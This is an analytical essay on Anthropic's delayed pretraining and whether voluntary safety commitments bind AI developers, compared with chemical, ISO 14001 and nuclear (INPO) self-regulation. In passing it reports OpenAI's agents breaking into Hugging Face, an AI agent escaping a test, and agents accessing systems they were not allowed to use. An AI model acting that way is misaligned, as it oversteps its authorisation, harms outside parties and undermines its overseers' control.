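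On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if the work is not good enough by January.

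Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so the pause did not reduce its current revenue, but it did give rivals time to catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead.

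OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the pause. Anthropic's delay was longer, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. That makes it better evidence that a developer will give something up for safety before something goes wrong.

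By Amodei's account, Anthropic decided that its next models needed a higher standard and delayed training to meet it. Because the company wanted to slow down, the delay is weak evidence that a commitment can bind a developer against its wishes. The same managers chose the standard and the delay, and they could have shortened the delay without breaking any rule. Anthropic had removed its general promise to pause nine months earlier, so it slowed down without one. A company with such a promise might have rewritten it and carried on.

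A company's past restraint therefore does not reliably predict what it will do next. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a writer who follows the industry closely, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, had made a similar point in Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns. He called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

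Another of Anthropic's measures looks more like a rule. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. The length is fixed in advance, so an observer with access to the company could tell whether Anthropic had kept to it. The commitment would be hardest to keep if a rival released a stronger model early in the wait.

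The definition of accountability used in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) requires that outsiders can see what a company does, that a competent body can demand an explanation, and that this body can impose consequences. Anthropic's outside evaluators could meet the first condition. But nobody can penalise the company for cutting the 14-day wait to seven days unless it writes the wait into the framework that California law requires it to follow.

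Amodei accepts that voluntary steps are not enough. He wants to formalise Anthropic's measures over time and has proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. Such a law in the US would weaken the main excuse for abandoning a promise to pause, because a developer's closest American rivals would have to follow the same rules, though companies could still point to Chinese competitors.

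## When have voluntary codes worked in other industries?

AI companies' safety promises are only a few years old, so nobody knows how well they will last. Chemical companies, nuclear power operators and many manufacturers adopted voluntary codes much earlier, and researchers have had decades to study the results.

### When does a costly promise pay?

For voluntary schemes, the formula for when a company obeys a rule must also include *B*, the benefit of belonging, such as advice from other members. A company that cares only about money will keep a promise that costs *C* when *C* is less than *p* × *L* + *B*, where *p* × *L* is still the expected loss from a breach.

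Suppose the promise costs the company $20 million to keep. If the company breaks it, it forfeits a $5 million benefit and has a 10% chance of being caught, which would lose it another $50 million. Breaking the promise saves $20 million and has an expected loss of only $10 million (0.1 × 50 + 5), so the company breaks it. If better inspections raise the chance of detection to 50%, the expected loss rises to $30 million (0.5 × 50 + 5), and the company complies.

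The good reputation that comes with joining a voluntary code gives a company a reason to comply only if the company would lose it by breaking the code. If no member is ever expelled, a company can keep that reputation without following the rules.

Competition makes promises harder to keep. Suppose five companies each expect to lose 30 if they break a promise. Keeping it costs each company 20, plus 4 for every rival that breaks it and can therefore charge less. If two rivals cheat, the cost is 28 and a company still complies. If three cheat, the cost rises to 32, so the other two give up as well. The same penalties can therefore support an industry in which everyone complies or one in which nobody does. *Policing pollution*, a Criminology Research Council study of the chemical industry, similarly argues that voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on forcing the minority to follow the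 code.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Canadian companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which the main American trade association made a condition of membership in 1989.

Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

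King and Lenox measured the results with the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government database to which factories report their toxic chemical emissions each year. They studied 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

Companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than average for their size and branch of the industry, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. But the researchers found no significant change in performance among companies that joined late or left early. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed it. Toxic emissions fell by nearly half industry-wide over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that had nothing to do with the programme.

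Companies chose whether to join, so it is difficult to compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by predicting membership from factors that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, but would not directly change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes.

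Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain, but neither the paper nor an earlier draft found a meaningful reduction. The draft used a smaller sample and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% decrease to a 12% increase.

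A code against pollution could end up increasing it. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen", making it harder for campaigners and customers to single out bad companies when good ones carry the same label. In the model, joining therefore lowers *p*.

Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still have saved about $180 million a year.

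A plausible explanation for the difference, based on the model, is that members kept the promises that also served their own interests. An explosion is hard to hide, and it can destroy the company's own equipment and stop production. A company that uses other members' safety advice therefore gets much of the benefit itself, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours.

### What changed when auditors arrived

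The American association later required outside certification. According to the working paper *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), independent audits began in 2005, and every member had to complete them by the end of 2007. The auditors visited company headquarters and individual sites.

The audits do not appear to have made much difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published version of that paper, compared emissions from members' plants with those from other chemical plants before and after the change. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant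 effect. Both studies could have missed small improvements.

One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution but set no limit on its emissions. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. Such audits raise the chance of catching a company with missing procedures but hardly change the chance of penalising one that pollutes heavily.

The working paper also reports that laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Members and non-members therefore already had to do many of the same things by the time audits began.

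### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, has required outside audits for certification from the start. Like Responsible Care, it lets each company choose its own environmental targets.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after controlling for past emissions and violations. A companion paper on nearly 3,700 facilities found that certification also improved compliance with the law.

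Researchers disagree about whether certification reduces pollution. The working paper by Vidovic and colleagues cites a 2005 study by King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak, in which certification showed that a facility was trying to improve its environmental management but was not associated with lower emissions. However, Michael Toffel found in 2006 that certified facilities cut pollution more than others, and Michael Russo found in 2009 that emissions fell the longer a facility had been certified. Some of the earliest favourable results are unreliable because the researchers surveyed only certified companies or asked managers to judge a scheme they had probably chosen themselves.

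Most facilities with an environmental management system never have it certified, as *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) notes. This makes the effect of certification even harder to isolate. If certified facilities pollute less than those with no system, the reason may be the system itself, and the audit may have added little. Facilities also apply the standard very differently. Some redesign their production, while others mainly write documents, so an average effect is a poor guide to any one certified facility.

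ISO 14001 has probably helped some facilities, but the evidence is too mixed to treat certification as proof of better performance. Its record is still better than Responsible Care's record on pollution.

### How the nuclear industry checks itself

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within months, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The companies knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

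The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential inquiry that examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, described how its inspections worked in about 2010:

1. A team of about 20 people prepares for two weeks using data from the plant. Some are permanent inspectors and others work for different nuclear companies, but none may come from the company under inspection.
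2. The team spends two weeks at the plant, where it watches people work and tests operators on a simulator.
3. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and sends its report to the company, which has to explain how it will fix any problems.
4. Once a year, INPO's president shows every plant's grade to the chief executives of all the nuclear companies in a private meeting. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot.

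INPO inspected each site every two years, and it now also monitors plants between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how managers can use INPO's data to compare their reactors with the rest of the industry.

The companies' shared insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees the grades and charges higher premiums for badly rated plants. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its insurance. By the time of the commission's report, no company had left.

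But INPO has no legal power over its members. That power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report to Congress, found that the NRC's inspectors had to read INPO's reports and make sure companies had told the agency about any serious problems. The inspectors were not supposed to base regulatory action on the reports themselves.

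The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needs the regulator. INPO's president described its warnings in a letter that an executive at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO warned the company about declining performance in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant its lowest grade and complained that managers were defensive. The plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC closed it after confirming reports of operators sleeping in the control room (Stello, 1988).

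The private warnings and low grades had failed for more than two years. After the shutdown, INPO had much more influence. It organised an industry panel that criticised the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The closure cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. If the company had expected a 10% chance of that loss, it would have been worth spending up to $25 million to prevent it.

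American nuclear plants have become much safer since then. The NRC reports that unplanned reactor shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007, and that workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every nuclear company joined, leaving no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own supervision over the same period.

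INPO also had unusual advantages. Ellis, a former head of the organisation, lists several in a presentation: the companies served different regions and competed little, used almost identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect. Safety often paid for itself too. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told E&E News that restarting a reactor after even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

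### The conditions that recur

The cases differ in four ways that affect whether a company has reason to keep its promise:

| | Outside monitoring | Sanctions | Few firms with a shared reputation | Threat of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Not required | Expulsion, never used | Shared reputation, but many firms | Weak link to the code | No fall in pollution, fewer accidents |
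| Responsible Care from 2005 | Audits of management systems | Loss of membership | Same | Weak link to the code | No clear further effect |
| ISO 14001 | Audits of management systems | Loss of certificate | No | Weak link to the standard | Mixed |
| INPO | Long inspections by experts | Higher premiums, pressure from other executives | Yes | Regulator can close a plant | Large improvement, cause uncertain |

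Monitoring seems to work only if inspectors look at what the company does as well as its documents, and if their findings lead to consequences. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly concludes from King's research that effective programmes have impartial checks and use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members.

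Governments can drop the threat of law once companies make promises. The National Commission describes how American electricity companies opposed rules on toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan. The federal government stepped back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee broke and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Another voluntary scheme let large investment banks assess their own risks, and the head of the agency that ran it called it "fundamentally flawed" after the 2008 financial crisis.

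These few cases cannot prove that all four conditions are necessary. INPO had all four at once, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

The threat of law is the condition that most clearly applies to AI developers, at least in the EU and California, though it is weaker at the US federal level.

Outside monitoring of AI developers is only beginning. Anthropic has agreed to admit permanent evaluators, which is closer to an INPO inspection than to a paperwork audit, but one company's decision does not create an industry-wide system. An AI version of INPO would also have to be separate from the industry's lobbyists. The National Commission insisted on this separation for the oil industry because its main trade association had long opposed stricter safety rules.

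Non-legal sanctions on AI developers are weak. No insurer does for AI what Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited does for reactors, and some insurers are excluding AI risks instead of pricing them. If the leading developers agreed to punish a member that released a dangerous model, they could face antitrust claims. King and Lenox identify the same antitrust obstacle for chemical companies.

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, which should make cooperation easier. But they compete much more directly than regional electricity companies did. A customer who stops trusting one chatbot can switch to another the same day, so an accident at one developer may help its rivals. A serious enough accident could still lead to restrictions on them all. Even with that shared risk, companies might find it cheaper to improve the industry's image than its safety, which King and Lenox warn can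 happen with trade associations.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI harms are harder to measure than chemical emissions or nuclear shutdowns. King and Lenox could compare chemical plants because American law required each one to report its emissions in pounds, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nuclear plants likewise have to report shutdowns to their regulator. There is no common unit for comparing a biased loan decision, help with a cyberattack and an AI agent's escape from a test, and some of these events can go unnoticed.

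Standard definitions and compulsory reporting would help with events that companies can count, such as agents accessing systems they were not supposed to use. They would help much less with the gravest risks, because a developer may go years without a catastrophe either because its precautions work or because it has been lucky.

Confidentiality is another problem. INPO keeps its reports private so that companies will speak openly, and GAO found that this sometimes left the public without information about safety problems. AI developers have even more reason to want secrecy, since an inspector on loan from a rival could learn how a new model works. Full-time inspectors who do not work for a competitor would reduce that risk, but salaries would have to be high enough to attract people with the right skills.

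AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. INPO's inspectors could return after two years and find the same reactor, while an AI developer may have replaced its main model several times. Inspectors would have to examine the developer's methods and latest models, and return whenever either changed substantially. Good practice would be harder to define, because a test that worked on one model might be useless for the next.

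INPO itself is now having trouble with new technology. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO. But only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April. Most of the start-ups that replied had not ruled out joining, and one hoped to join within the year. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit, partly because it did not yet know how the NRC would supervise small commercial reactors.
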